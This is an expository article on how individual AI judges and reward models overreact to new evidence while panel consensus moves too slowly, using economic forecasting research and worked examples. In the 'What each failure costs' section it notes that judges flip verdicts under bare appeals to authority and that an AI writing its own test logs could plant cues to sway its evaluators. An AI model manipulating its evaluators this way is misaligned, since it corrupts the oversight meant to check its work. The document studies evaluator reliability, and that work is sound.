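# Individual overreaction and slow consensus in panels of AI evaluators

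## What it means for an evaluator or a panel to react too much or too little

An AI evaluator is a model that assesses the output of another model. It may score an answer, rank it against another answer, or give a probability that it is correct. Developers rely on evaluators because people cannot read everything that current systems produce, and they often combine several in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result or a user's report of a fault, an evaluator's assessment should change, but it can change too much or too little. Economists who study professional forecasters have found groups in which the individual forecasts move too far on news while their average moves too little.

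### Judges, reward models and panels

A language-model judge is a general-purpose chat model that receives written instructions, a task and an answer, and returns its assessment as text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes pairwise judging, where the model outputs A, B or a tie, from pointwise judging, where it scores a single answer from 1 to 10.

A reward model's only output is a numerical score for an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the one people preferred, until the gap between two scores predicts the preference. Under the standard formula, given in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), a one-point lead means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Developers then use the scores in reinforcement learning from human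 feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which they adjust a language model so that its answers score higher.

A panel combines the outputs of several evaluators into one consensus, usually by majority vote or by taking the mean. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle political information, uses three small judges from different model families than the models under test, and two votes out of three settle a disagreement. The stated reasons for using this panel are lower cost, less noise and less of the bias that arises when a model grades text it recognises as its own. A panel of reward models is usually called an ensemble, and its consensus is the mean score or, for a more cautious estimate, the lowest score.

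Suppose throughout this section that an AI has written a program to meet a written specification. Nine judges each read the specification and the program and assess whether the program is correct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a panel of the same size, drawn from seven model families. The consensus is the mean of the nine assessments. The judges then receive a log from a run of the program's tests, and each gives a new assessment. Evaluators already work with this kind of material. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 independently assessed the work of coding agents with access to the execution feedback and the benchmark's test results.

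### Evidence, revision, error and gain

A test log is evidence about a program to the extent that it would tend to look different if the program were faulty. If correct and faulty programs pass a test equally often, passing it is no evidence of correctness. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) applies this in its instructions for a judge that compares two programs by their test outcomes alone. The judge must answer "uncertain" when the outcomes are the same for both programs or have no bearing on correctness. It must also check each test against the task description, since the test itself may be wrong.

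Bayesian updating determines how far the log should move a judge by combining the probability before the evidence with how likely that evidence is under each possibility. Suppose a judge starts at 60% that a program is correct, and past records show that correct programs pass this test suite 90% of the time (an unreliable test accounts for the rest) and faulty ones pass 30% of the time. Out of 100 such programs, 60 are correct and 54 of those pass, while 40 are faulty and 12 of those pass. A pass therefore leaves 54 correct programs among 66, so the judge's probability should rise from 60% to about 82%. A failure leaves 6 correct programs among 34, so it should drop to about 18%.

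The revision is the new assessment minus the old one, here 22 points up after a pass or 42 points down after a failure. The error is the true value minus the current assessment, where the true value is 100 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one, so a positive error means the assessment was too low. An evaluator at 82% has an error of +18 if the program turns out correct and −82 if it does not, and neither outcome shows that 82% was wrong. Over many programs, though, a Bayesian evaluator's errors average zero both after upward revisions and after downward ones.

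We can recognise the other kinds of judge by the errors that follow their revisions. A judge that goes to 95% after every pass ends up 13 points too high on average, so its upward revisions tend to precede negative errors. This pattern is called overreaction. A judge that stops at 70% ends up 12 points too low, and its upward revisions precede positive errors. When a consensus shows this second pattern, it is called sluggish. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) interpret economic forecasters' errors in the same way in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*.

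The calculation needs the 90% and the 30%, which in code review have to be estimated from finished cases. *BayesBench* (2026) avoids the need for such estimates by using an old psychology experiment, in which the experimenter draws chips one at a time from one of two bags with different mixes of colours and asks, after each draw, how likely it is that the chips came from each bag. The correct probability is known at every step, and the benchmark's results show departures from it along the way that checking only the final answer can miss.

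For scores on a scale, gain is the more convenient measure. Suppose a judge's current score is 5 out of 10 and the log alone would justify an 8. The surprise is the 3-point difference. If the judge moves to 6.2, it has moved 40% of the way, so its gain is 0.4. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) describes the gain as the weight on new information relative to the previous forecast. The best gain is 1 when the signal reveals the truth exactly, and it falls as the signal gets noisier.

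### The member's standard and the panel's standard

A panel member's reaction should be judged against the evidence that member had, and the consensus against all the evidence the members had between them. With nine judges, these can be very different amounts of evidence, so a shift that is too large given one member's evidence can be too small given the panel's.

As an illustration, suppose nine judges each take their own reading of a program's quality from a long log, with independent errors. Before seeing the log, every judge scores the program 5. Quality varies across programs around 5 with a variance of 1, and the error in a single reading has a variance of 2. The best gain for a judge with one reading is then 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Averaging nine readings cuts the error variance to 2/9, so the best gain for someone who has all nine is 1/(1 + 2/9), or about 0.82.

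If every judge uses a gain of 0.5, each moves 1.5 times as far as its own reading justifies. Suppose the nine readings for a program average 7. Each judge moves by half of its own surprise, so the consensus moves by half of the mean surprise, from 5 to 6. The nine readings together justified a move to 6.6. Every judge has therefore overreacted, yet the consensus has moved too little. These findings are consistent because the first compares the gain of 0.5 with the 0.33 justified by a single reading, and the second compares it with the 0.82 justified by all nine. Any gain between 0.33 and 0.82 would produce both failures.

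Bordalo and colleagues give the same explanation for their forecasters, who each react too strongly to their own signal and not at all to the signals the others have. Averaging cancels much of the scatter, so the mean reading deserves far more trust than any single one. But each judge has already discounted its reading as if no others existed, and averaging does not correct for that.

A slow consensus therefore doesn't prove that any judge is at fault. If all nine judges used the ideal gain of one third, each would be reacting correctly, but the consensus would stop at 5.7, further behind the evidence than before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces this point to an exchange among economists in the early 1980s, which showed that when forecasters each use partial information efficiently, their average forecast fails a test of efficiency meant for individuals.

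The example assumes that the judges make different mistakes. If all nine take the same reading from the log, with the same error, the nine readings give no more information than one. The best gain for the panel then drops back to a third, and a consensus that moves by half has overreacted, as have its members. Real panels may be closer to this case than their size suggests, since Kohli's nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

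### Three occasions for updating

Scores change for several reasons, and the standards above apply only where the change is a response to evidence.

In the running case, the program and the judges stay the same and the log is new. Even here, there are two ways to get the second assessment. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026), which describes an automatic interviewer for job candidates, tried one judge that rereads all the evidence at each turn and another that also receives its own previous belief and is told to attend to what has changed. Both methods give a before and an after, but a judge that sees its old number may stick to it, so anyone comparing panels should know which method each one uses.

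The nearest measured equivalent of the test log is in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), where six models reviewed short programs with and without the results of running the examples printed in the requirement. Among 2,536 paired verdicts on programs labelled correct, 96 rejections became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. In total, 6% of verdicts changed, and more than a third of the changes were in the wrong direction. The two verdicts in each pair came from separate requests, so the changes include reading noise, the random variation in an evaluator's output when the same input runs again. Among 3,341 requests that the system happened to answer twice, 2.6% of the verdicts changed with no new evidence. The 6% figure also doesn't show that the models reacted too little. The printed examples may be weak evidence, since Farrag found defects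 in 79 programs that had already passed a test-based audit of their labels.

An evaluator's scores can also change when developers retrain it. In the iterated form of RLHF that Wolf and colleagues studied, developers collect new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model, and use it to train the language model further. Their experiments repeated this for four rounds. Here the new evidence is the preference labels, which change the reward model itself. The size of the revision is the difference between the scores that the old and new reward models give the same answer.

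Between two retrainings of the reward model, the language model keeps changing while the reward model stays the same. The average score usually rises because the reward model is scoring different answers, and its score for any given answer does not change. Wolf and colleagues describe the danger of this stage, called overoptimisation, in which the language model gradually moves towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and high scores no longer indicate that people would be satisfied.

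A fixed reward model can thus update only in the sense of the running case, by reading a changed input. It turns text into a number, so the same prompt and answer produce the same number whatever the tests have since found. Appending the test log to the text may change the number. If the model was trained only on prompts and answers without logs, it is an open question whether the number will change by a sensible amount.

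Replacing a judge with a newer version can also change the scores, but this change is not one of the three. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, concludes that a replacement can shift the whole scale, reorder the items or fail to distinguish them, and that no single correction recovers the old scores. The difference between the new judge's score and the old judge's is not a revision in the sense used here.

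### What each failure costs

Overreaction makes verdicts unstable and gives influence to whoever controls the last thing an evaluator reads. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between pairs of answers and then challenged the choice. Repeating the original question changed 2 of 200 verdicts. Challenges in favour of the losing answer overturned 49% of verdicts, and 74% when they said that outside experts disagreed. Some challenges contained arguments, which might justify a change of verdict, but an unexplained appeal to experts is weak evidence about two texts that the judge has already read. Of the reversals that could be checked against human preferences, 64% moved away from the answer that people preferred. Six of the eight entries in the resulting ranking changed place.

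Those figures come from a stress test in which every challenge opposed the first verdict. When the experimenters chose which answer the challenge would favour without regard to that verdict, 19% of verdicts changed and the overall ranking held. Both judges are also several generations old. Still, the weakness also appears outside conversation. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that cues about authority or length in the prompt raised the accuracy of code judges when they pointed to the right answer and sharply lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one. An AI that writes its own comments or test log could supply such cues.

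A panel that reacts too little takes longer to detect a change in quality. Suppose the true quality of a system's answers falls from 8 to 6 after a bad release, and its developers have set an alarm for a consensus below 6.4. Ignoring noise, a panel that closes 82% of the remaining gap with each round of evidence reaches 6.36 in the first round and sets off the alarm. A panel that closes half the gap each round reaches 7, then 6.5, and sets off the alarm only in the third round, at 6.25. The same delay applies to improvements, so a release that fixes the fault may keep failing review after it deserves to pass.

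Direct measurements of this delay in AI panels are hard to find. The closest evidence is about reward models that became outdated because they weren't retrained, which is a different cause with a similar effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, reports that reward models picked the preferred answer in about 55 to 60% of ordinary chat comparisons from later batches of data, and in 50 to 55% of interactive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on a batch rose after the developers trained on it. In economics, the average loss from a slow consensus looks smaller. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation that adjusting consensus forecasts for their slowness would have cut the mean squared error by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. Such an average can greatly understate the loss for someone watching for a regression, because the errors of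 a slow consensus are largest just after something has changed.

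## What surveys of economic forecasters show

Economists can look for overreaction and sluggishness because their surveys record several forecasts of the same outcome. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters each quarter predict American inflation, output, unemployment and other variables for the current quarter and the next four. A forecaster who predicts fourth-quarter inflation in February predicts it again in May, so economists can measure how much the forecast changed and, once the official figure is out, how far off each forecast was.

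### Regressing errors on revisions

The usual test fits a straight line to many such pairs:

error = a + b × revision + chance

If the slope b is zero, the size and direction of a revision do not help predict the error. A positive slope means the forecast moved too little, and a negative slope means it moved too far. *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing* (Bürgi and Ortiz, 2022) traces the method to Nordhaus (1987), but it became standard after Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied it to the consensus. Earlier tests had looked for any published figure that could predict forecasters' errors, and a researcher who tries enough figures will find one by luck. Coibion and Gorodnichenko chose the revision because theory predicts the sign of its slope and explains what its size means.

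Suppose the consensus has a gain of G relative to the best forecast anyone could make with all the available information. If that forecast differs from the old one by D, the revision is G × D and the part left open is (1 − G) × D, which becomes the average error. Dividing the second by the first gives the slope:

b = (1 − G) / G, and therefore G = 1 / (1 + b)

For inflation, Bordalo and colleagues cite a slope of 1.2 from the 2015 version of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's paper, which implies a gain of 1/2.2, or about 0.45. When the consensus forecast of inflation rises from 2% to 2.5%, inflation turns out to be 3.1% on average, so the forecast rose by 0.5 points when it should have risen by 1.1. The average slope across 13 variables was lower, about 0.7.

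Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that two different accounts lead to the same formula. In the first, forecasters update only occasionally but are fully informed when they do, and a slope of 1.2 implies six to seven months between updates. In the second, forecasters update continually, but each receives noisy information and so sensibly gives it less than full weight. The first account implies the same slope for every variable. In the data the slopes differ, and part of the difference is related to how persistent and noisy each variable is, as the second account predicts.

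Neither account involves a mistake by any forecaster. Both can be tested further because forecasters know their own revisions. Even forecasters who see only part of the evidence should not make errors that their own revisions predict, since they could have used the pattern to improve their forecasts. The slope for individuals should therefore be zero, whatever it is for the consensus.

### Twenty-two series

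Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on both individual and consensus forecasts. They used 22 series of forecasts from two surveys: the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants are anonymous, and Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 40 named financial institutions. The series cover 18 variables, four of which appear in both surveys, and the longest run from 1968 to 2016. Each forecast is for three quarters ahead. To estimate the individual coefficient, they pooled all the forecasters in one regression. As a check, they also ran a separate regression for each forecaster and took the median coefficient.

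The consensus coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and in 9 of them it differed from zero at the 5% significance level. The individual coefficient was negative in 14 series, 8 of them at the same level. These are some of the estimates:

| Series | Consensus coefficient | Individual coefficient | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 | Members move too far, consensus too little |
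| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 | Members move too far, consensus too little |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 | Consensus moves too little, members unclear |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 | Both move too little |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 | Members move too far, consensus about right |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 | Both move too far |

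The individual and consensus coefficients have opposite signs in nine of the 22 series, fewer than the two totals suggest. Both are positive in eight and negative in five. Nominal GDP is the only series where the signs are opposite and both coefficients are significant at the 5% level. However, the consensus coefficient is higher than the individual one in every series. This gives someone who runs a panel reason to expect the consensus to look slower than its members, but not to assume that the members overreact or that the consensus is slow in absolute terms.

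The pooled estimates may understate individual overreaction. A forecaster who is always too optimistic keeps getting bad news and revising downwards, but still ends up too high. Negative revisions then accompany negative errors, which raises the pooled slope even if the forecaster reacts to news correctly. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed each forecaster a separate average error, 16 of the 22 individual coefficients were negative, 12 of them significantly. Random noise in the recorded forecasts lowers the coefficients and can look like overreaction, but they stayed negative when errors at one horizon were paired with revisions at another.

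The exceptions may also be partly due to how the variables move. Unemployment and short-term interest rates often continue in one direction for a while and then reverse. When Bordalo and colleagues accounted for this, they found overreaction in these series too, because forecasters exaggerated both the continuation and the reversal.

### A gain too large for one signal and too small for all of them

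To explain how members can overreact while their average lags, Bordalo and colleagues suppose that each forecaster receives a private signal, equal to the true state of the economy plus noise that is independent of everyone else's. A Bayesian forecaster would apply the gain

G = Σ / (Σ + σ²)

where Σ is the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty before the signal and σ² is the variance of the noise. The forecasters in the model multiply this gain by 1 + θ:

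new estimate = old estimate + (1 + θ) × G × (signal − old estimate)

Forecasters with θ at zero are Bayesian, and those with θ at 0.5 react to news 50% more strongly than they should. The old estimate in the formula is undistorted, so one quarter's exaggeration does not carry over to the next.

θ is based on Kahneman and Tversky's work on representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely an outcome is by how well it fits the evidence, neglecting how common it is. After a strong quarter, a boom is more likely but may still be unlikely, and forecasters give it too much weight because the news brings it to mind. Bordalo and colleagues call the resulting beliefs diagnostic expectations.

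In this model the individual coefficient is

−θ(1 + θ) / ((1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the persistence of the variable. At θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 this comes to about −0.31. At θ = 0 it is zero, however noisy the signals are.

The consensus can still lag because no forecaster reacts to signals that only others saw. The nine judges in the earlier illustration, who had a best individual gain of one third and a θ of 0.5, lagged for the same reason. The model assumes so many forecasters that averaging removes the independent noise completely, so the best gain for the consensus is 1. The consensus therefore moves too little whenever (1 + θ) × G is below 1. With more precise signals, the result reverses. If G were 0.7, the same θ would give a gain of 1.05, and the consensus would overreact along with its members. Bordalo and colleagues need a gain above 1 to account for the forecasts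 of federal spending.

They estimated θ in three ways. Matching the variance of errors and revisions gave an average of 0.59. Working backwards from the individual regression coefficients gave an average of 0.42, and the single value that best fitted all the series was 0.5. The first method is the most informative because it finds overreaction without using the regression coefficients, which the model has to explain.

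The model also predicts that individual overreaction should be weaker for more persistent variables. In the 22 series, persistence and the individual coefficient had a correlation of 0.49, as predicted. In *Overreaction and Working Memory*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues found the same tendency in a large randomised experiment that controlled both the process participants forecast and the information they had. Participants overreacted to the latest observation, especially when the process had little persistence and the forecast looked far ahead. The experiment supports the view that how people form beliefs contributes to overreaction, although Afrouzi and colleagues add that commonly used models do not easily account for how much the overreaction varied.

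#### When more of the information is public

Suppose forecasters see both a public and a private signal, and the public signal becomes more precise while the private one becomes less precise, leaving total precision unchanged. Bordalo and colleagues prove that the individual coefficient stays the same and the consensus coefficient falls. Each forecaster has as much information as before and overreacts to it as much as before. But everyone now shares more of that information, so less of it is scattered among individual forecasters and missing from the consensus. If enough of the information is public, the consensus can overreact.

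This may explain why the consensus showed little sluggishness for long-term interest rates, since market prices give all forecasters much of the same information. But it doesn't explain why the consensus coefficients for short-term rates, which are also market prices, were about 0.6. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's findings on large shocks support the explanation better. Sluggishness fell substantially after a few quarters of recession, and forecasts made shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which no forecaster could have missed, showed no important sluggishness.

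Errors in public signals also lower the consensus coefficient. Such an error enters everyone's forecast, so averaging doesn't remove it, and it moves the revision and the subsequent forecast error in opposite directions. The coefficient can therefore be near zero even when the consensus still leaves out much of its members' private information.

### Rival explanations of the overreaction

Several other models produce a slow consensus and overreacting individuals, so finding both patterns does little to identify the cause. For instance, *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information* (2026) reproduces both by adding noisy signals to adaptive expectations, an old theory in which people adjust their forecasts mechanically to past outcomes. Economists have tried to separate the explanations by studying how forecasters respond to public information. If people exaggerate all news, as in diagnostic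 expectations, they should overreact to public news too.

#### Overconfidence in private information

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found the familiar pair of slopes for inflation between 1970 and 2020, 1.12 for the consensus and −0.20 for individuals. They then regressed individual errors on public signals. Forecasters overreacted to the consensus from the previous survey and to the latest inflation figure, and underreacted to changes in the exchange rate and the unemployment rate. Uniform exaggeration cannot produce this mixture. Neither can ordinary overconfidence in one's own signal, because in their model an overconfident forecaster still uses public signals correctly given everything else.

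Broer and Kohlhas's explanation is that forecasters think their private information is more precise than it is, and also better than other people's. Most public figures reflect what other people know and do, so a forecaster with a low opinion of others misreads those figures. The forecaster may give a figure too little weight because it seems imprecise, or may think that others respond weakly to news, take a small change in the figure as a sign of big news, and overreact. Broer and Kohlhas support the claim about precision with forecasters' 95% ranges for inflation, which contained the outcome only 72 to 85% of the time, depending on the method of estimation. The evidence that forecasters think their information is better than other people's is less direct. It comes from a survey of firm managers in New Zealand, whose answers implied that they thought their own expectations were 45% more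 accurate than those of others.

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used the survey form to get a cleaner measure of public news. The form shows forecasters the latest official figures as they enter their predictions. The public news for each forecaster is the difference between those figures and what that person had predicted for them in the previous survey. The paper splits every revision into a part due to public news, a part due to the forecaster's prior belief, and a remainder that should mostly reflect private information. For most variables and horizons, forecasters overreacted to the remainder and underreacted to the public news. For every variable and horizon, they stayed too close to their prior beliefs.

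A single mistake, overrating private signals, can account for all of this. Forecasters who make it overreact to new private signals. They also trust their prior beliefs too much, because they built those beliefs from earlier private signals, and so they give too little weight to public news. Adam and colleagues estimate that forecasters understate the standard deviation of their private noise by a factor of two to five. Even at a factor of two, a judge whose best gain is one third would use two thirds, because halving the standard deviation cuts the assumed noise variance to a quarter.

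Bordalo and colleagues object that the federal spending forecasts seem to require a gain above 1, which overconfidence cannot produce because 1 is the right gain for a perfectly precise signal. This is a fair point about one or two series, but for the others, overconfidence and diagnostic expectations may be similar explanations. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) propose a later form of diagnostic expectations in which people overreact more to weaker signals and also become overconfident.

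#### Incentives to stand out

Forecasters sell their services, and they gain more from being right when everyone else is wrong than from being right along with everyone else. Gemmi and Valchev (2026) argue in *Biased surveys* that forecasters therefore exaggerate what only they know and play down what others also know, so their reports differ from their beliefs even if those beliefs are Bayesian. An incentive to stay close to the crowd would instead make individuals underreact, which is not the usual finding.

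The working paper Gemmi and Valchev (2023) tests how forecasters respond to the part of the previous consensus that surprised them. It reports that they consistently underreacted to this surprise while overreacting to the rest of their information. Broer and Kohlhas had found overreaction to the same consensus, but they used its level, much of which a forecaster would already have expected. The surprise is the better measure because forecasters should update only on the new part of a signal.

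Overconfidence could explain underreaction to public news about as well as an incentive to stand out could. To separate the two, Gemmi and Valchev examined the Federal Reserve's Greenbook forecasts, which lack that incentive because they serve internal policy and stay unpublished for five years. They found neither overreaction nor underreaction. This is some evidence for the incentive explanation, but a large staff produces the Greenbook together and may weigh evidence differently from a single forecaster for reasons other than publicity.

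Bordalo and colleagues doubted that incentives were the main cause of overreaction because it also appears in the anonymous survey. Gemmi and Valchev reply that the same people publish forecasts under their own names elsewhere and, for convenience, submit the same numbers to the survey. Their reply seems plausible and weakens the argument from anonymity, but it does not explain the overreaction in Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment, where participants had no clients to impress.

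Exaggerating private signals can make the consensus more accurate, whatever causes the exaggeration. This happened with the nine judges, whose average came closer to the evidence when each overreacted than when each used the ideal gain. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that strategic reporting makes the consensus 30 to 100% more precise than the average of the forecasters' true beliefs would be. If so, persuading every forecaster to report honestly would improve the individual forecasts but make their average less accurate.

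#### Keeping the annual forecast fixed

The survey requires quarterly forecasts to agree with the forecast for the year. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% in each quarter and the first quarter comes in at 3%. If the forecaster leaves the annual average at 2%, the forecasts for the other three quarters must each fall by a third of a point. No news about those quarters justifies the cut, so their outcomes will tend to exceed the new forecasts. Downward revisions then precede positive errors, and the regression shows overreaction even though the forecaster was too slow to change the annual forecast.

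Bürgi and Ortiz found some evidence of this behaviour. Forecasters who raised their forecast for the current quarter tended to lower their forecast for three quarters ahead, after controlling for their revisions to the quarters in between. The average offset was small, about 0.02 points for each point of revision. Even so, in a model that also allowed for diagnostic expectations, they attributed about 40 to 80% of the overreaction in output forecasts to annual smoothing, depending on the measure. The published version, *Overreaction through anchoring* (Bürgi and Ortiz, 2026), concludes more cautiously that uniform overreaction to news plays a more limited role than others have supposed.

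### Whether the coefficients hold still

All these explanations assume a stable pattern, which Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) dispute in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*. (REH is the rational expectations hypothesis, that forecasters make the best use of their information.) They ran a separate inflation regression for each of 24 forecasters who had made more than 50 revisions between 1969 and 2014. The slope was significantly negative for only five forecasters, positive for two, and indistinguishable from zero for the other 17.

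Finding significantly negative slopes for only five of 24 forecasters (21%) is, on its own, weak evidence against overreaction, because a slope of −0.2 is hard to detect in about 50 observations. Bordalo and colleagues had reported similar results. For most variables, 20 to 30% of their forecasters had significantly negative slopes and about 5% had significantly positive ones.

Frydman and Stillwagon's more serious finding is that the regression coefficients changed over time. Using a method that lets the constant and the slope shift at different dates, they found at least one break in each of the 24 regressions, and a break in the slope in 15. With a more common test, which forces the two to shift together, they found breaks in 13. An average over the whole period can therefore combine overreaction in some years with underreaction in others.

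The consensus coefficient may be no steadier. Tabor's *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports joint work with Frydman in which the slope for inflation was 1.12 in the 1970s but only 0.07 from 1980 to 2019, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this evidence, the best-known example of a slow consensus comes largely from one decade of unusual inflation. Broer and Kohlhas found more persistence in one-year forecasts. After 1992 their consensus slope was 0.57, about half its full-period value, while the individual slope strengthened to −0.38. Individual overreaction in inflation forecasts thus seems to have persisted while much of the consensus's slowness faded.

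### Explanations that need no reputation

Software can also make forecast errors that are predictable from its revisions. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2023) trained three standard statistical methods to predict company earnings and regressed the forecast errors on the revisions for nearly 100,000 company-years. For forecasts one year ahead, the slopes were between 0.006 and 0.058, compared with 0.114 for the consensus of human analysts. For forecasts two years ahead, the software overreacted strongly, with slopes from −0.23 to −0.61, while the analysts' slope was close to zero.

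Frank and colleagues attribute these slopes to a balance between two opposing effects. The methods shrink the weight they place on their inputs to avoid fitting noise, which makes forecasts move too little. Noise in the inputs makes forecasts move when nothing real has changed, which looks like overreaction. When they increased the shrinkage, the slope rose, as they had predicted. Slopes were also more negative for young companies and those that spent heavily on research, whose accounts are less useful for predicting future earnings.

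They conclude that a forecaster who fails the test may be using sound statistics. This conclusion is better supported for one-year forecasts, where the most accurate method had a 7% lower mean squared error than the analysts. At two years, the method with the steepest negative slope had about twice the analysts' mean squared error. Their theoretical forecaster uses only the latest signal. A forecaster who combined old and new signals by Bayes' rule would have an individual slope of zero, so part of what they describe results from discarding earlier signals.

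These methods are far simpler than a language-model judge, but they show that overreaction does not require emotion or ambition. Among the economists' explanations, scattered information is the easiest to apply to AI panels. It requires only that panel members hold different evidence, or read the same evidence with independent errors, and do not learn what the others found. Judges that all read a log the same way are more like forecasters who see the same public signal.

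An inflated gain, meaning too much weight on new information, has the same arithmetic effect on an AI evaluator's estimates as on a forecaster's, whatever causes it. The explanation based on what comes to a forecaster's mind is about people, and there is no reason to assume it applies to a language model. Overconfidence is easier to transfer because it means treating a reading as more precise than it is. Anyone with finished cases can check for it by comparing a judge's stated probabilities with the outcomes.

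AI judges mostly lack the forecasters' incentive to stand out. A judge has no clients, and it gains nothing from being right alone unless its developers train or select judges in a contest that rewards only the winner. Annual smoothing may have a counterpart in scoring forms whose sub-scores must add up to an overall score. If a judge raises its score for correctness after reading a test log but keeps the total at 7, it has to lower its score for something not covered in the log.

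Instability is likely to be a greater problem for AI evaluators than for human forecasters, since developers can replace a judge or rewrite its instructions in a day. Coefficients that a team estimated before such a change may no longer describe its current panel.

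## When a panel of AI evaluators would be slow

Scattered information can make a panel of AI evaluators slow, but only if averaging pools enough of it to justify a larger move than the individual judges made. Whether it does depends on how noisy each judge's reading is, how strongly each judge overreacts, and how many independent readings the panel contains. Bordalo and colleagues derived the condition for a very large group of forecasters. AI panels are small, so the condition has to be adjusted for their size.

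### How many independent readings a slow panel needs

Suppose again that judges score a program and then read its test log. Let q be the gap between the program's true quality and the panel's starting score, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across programs. Each judge's reading of the log equals q plus noise, and the noise has variance v. A Bayesian judge would move by 1/(1 + v) of its reading. These judges move further by a factor of 1 + θ, like the forecasters in the diagnostic model:

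revision = g × (q + noise), where g = (1 + θ)/(1 + v)

The results that follow are arithmetic on this idealised panel, with assumed values for v and θ. They are not measurements of real judges.

The slope in the error-on-revision regression is the covariance of error and revision, divided by the variance of the revision. The error is q minus the revision. The revision has a covariance of g with q and a variance of g²(1 + v), so

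individual coefficient = 1/(g(1 + v)) − 1 = −θ/(1 + θ)

The noise variance cancels, as it does in the forecasters' model.

Averaging n independent readings leaves q as it was and cuts the noise variance to v/n. The consensus moves by g times the mean reading, which gives

consensus coefficient = 1/(g(1 + v/n)) − 1

This is positive, and the panel is therefore slow, only if

n > (1 + θ)v/(v − θ)

When θ is at least v, no number of readings is enough, because each judge's gain is already 1 or more and no evidence warrants a gain above 1.

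Take v = 1 and θ = 0.5. A Bayesian judge would move by half of its reading, and these judges move by three quarters. The individual coefficient is −0.33 whatever the size of the panel, but the consensus coefficient changes sign:

| Independent judges | Gain their combined evidence warrants | Actual gain | Consensus coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
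| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.33 |

If the readings of nine such judges average 2 points below the starting score, the consensus falls by 1.5 points, but the evidence warrants a fall of 1.8. With two judges and the same average reading, the consensus also falls by 1.5 points, although the evidence warrants a fall of only 1.33.

Other values of v and θ move the threshold a long way. This table gives the number of independent readings that a panel must exceed before it is slow:

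| Overreaction (θ) | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | never slow | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | never slow | never slow | 4 | 2.7 |

A panel is more likely to be slow when readings are noisier, because each judge then discounts its own reading more heavily. Overreaction offsets part of this discount and so makes the panel less likely to be slow.

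### Counting effective votes

The condition counts independent readings, and real judges make many of the same mistakes. If the noise in any two judges' readings has correlation r, the mean of k judges has a noise variance of v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. That is the variance that a smaller number of fully independent judges would leave, namely

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This number can replace n in the condition. It cannot exceed 1/r, however many judges join the panel. In the example that needs more than three independent readings, a panel with a correlation of 0.2 must have at least seven judges to be slow. With a correlation of 0.3 it must have at least 22, and at one third or above no panel is large enough.

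Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority. The correlation averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges accounted for 1.96 of these on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

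The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven. Weighting the judges by their accuracy or estimated error rates made up at most 11% of the shortfall.

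The number of effective votes was similar on other tasks. It was 2.35 and 2.48 on two further sets of language problems, and the best single judge beat the panel on both. It was 2.0 on a set of comparisons between pairs of answers, a task closer to what AI evaluators do in practice.

With 2.18 effective votes, v = 1 and θ = 0.5, the consensus coefficient is about −0.09, so the panel would overreact, although much less than its members. Adding more judges of the same kind would not make it slow, because the coefficient is still −0.04 at the maximum of about 2.6 effective votes. Human annotators were more independent in Kohli's data, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the task. With the same v and θ, a panel of them would have a coefficient between +0.07 and +0.14 and would be slow. Individual AI judges and people could therefore overreact to the same degree while their panels err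 in opposite directions.

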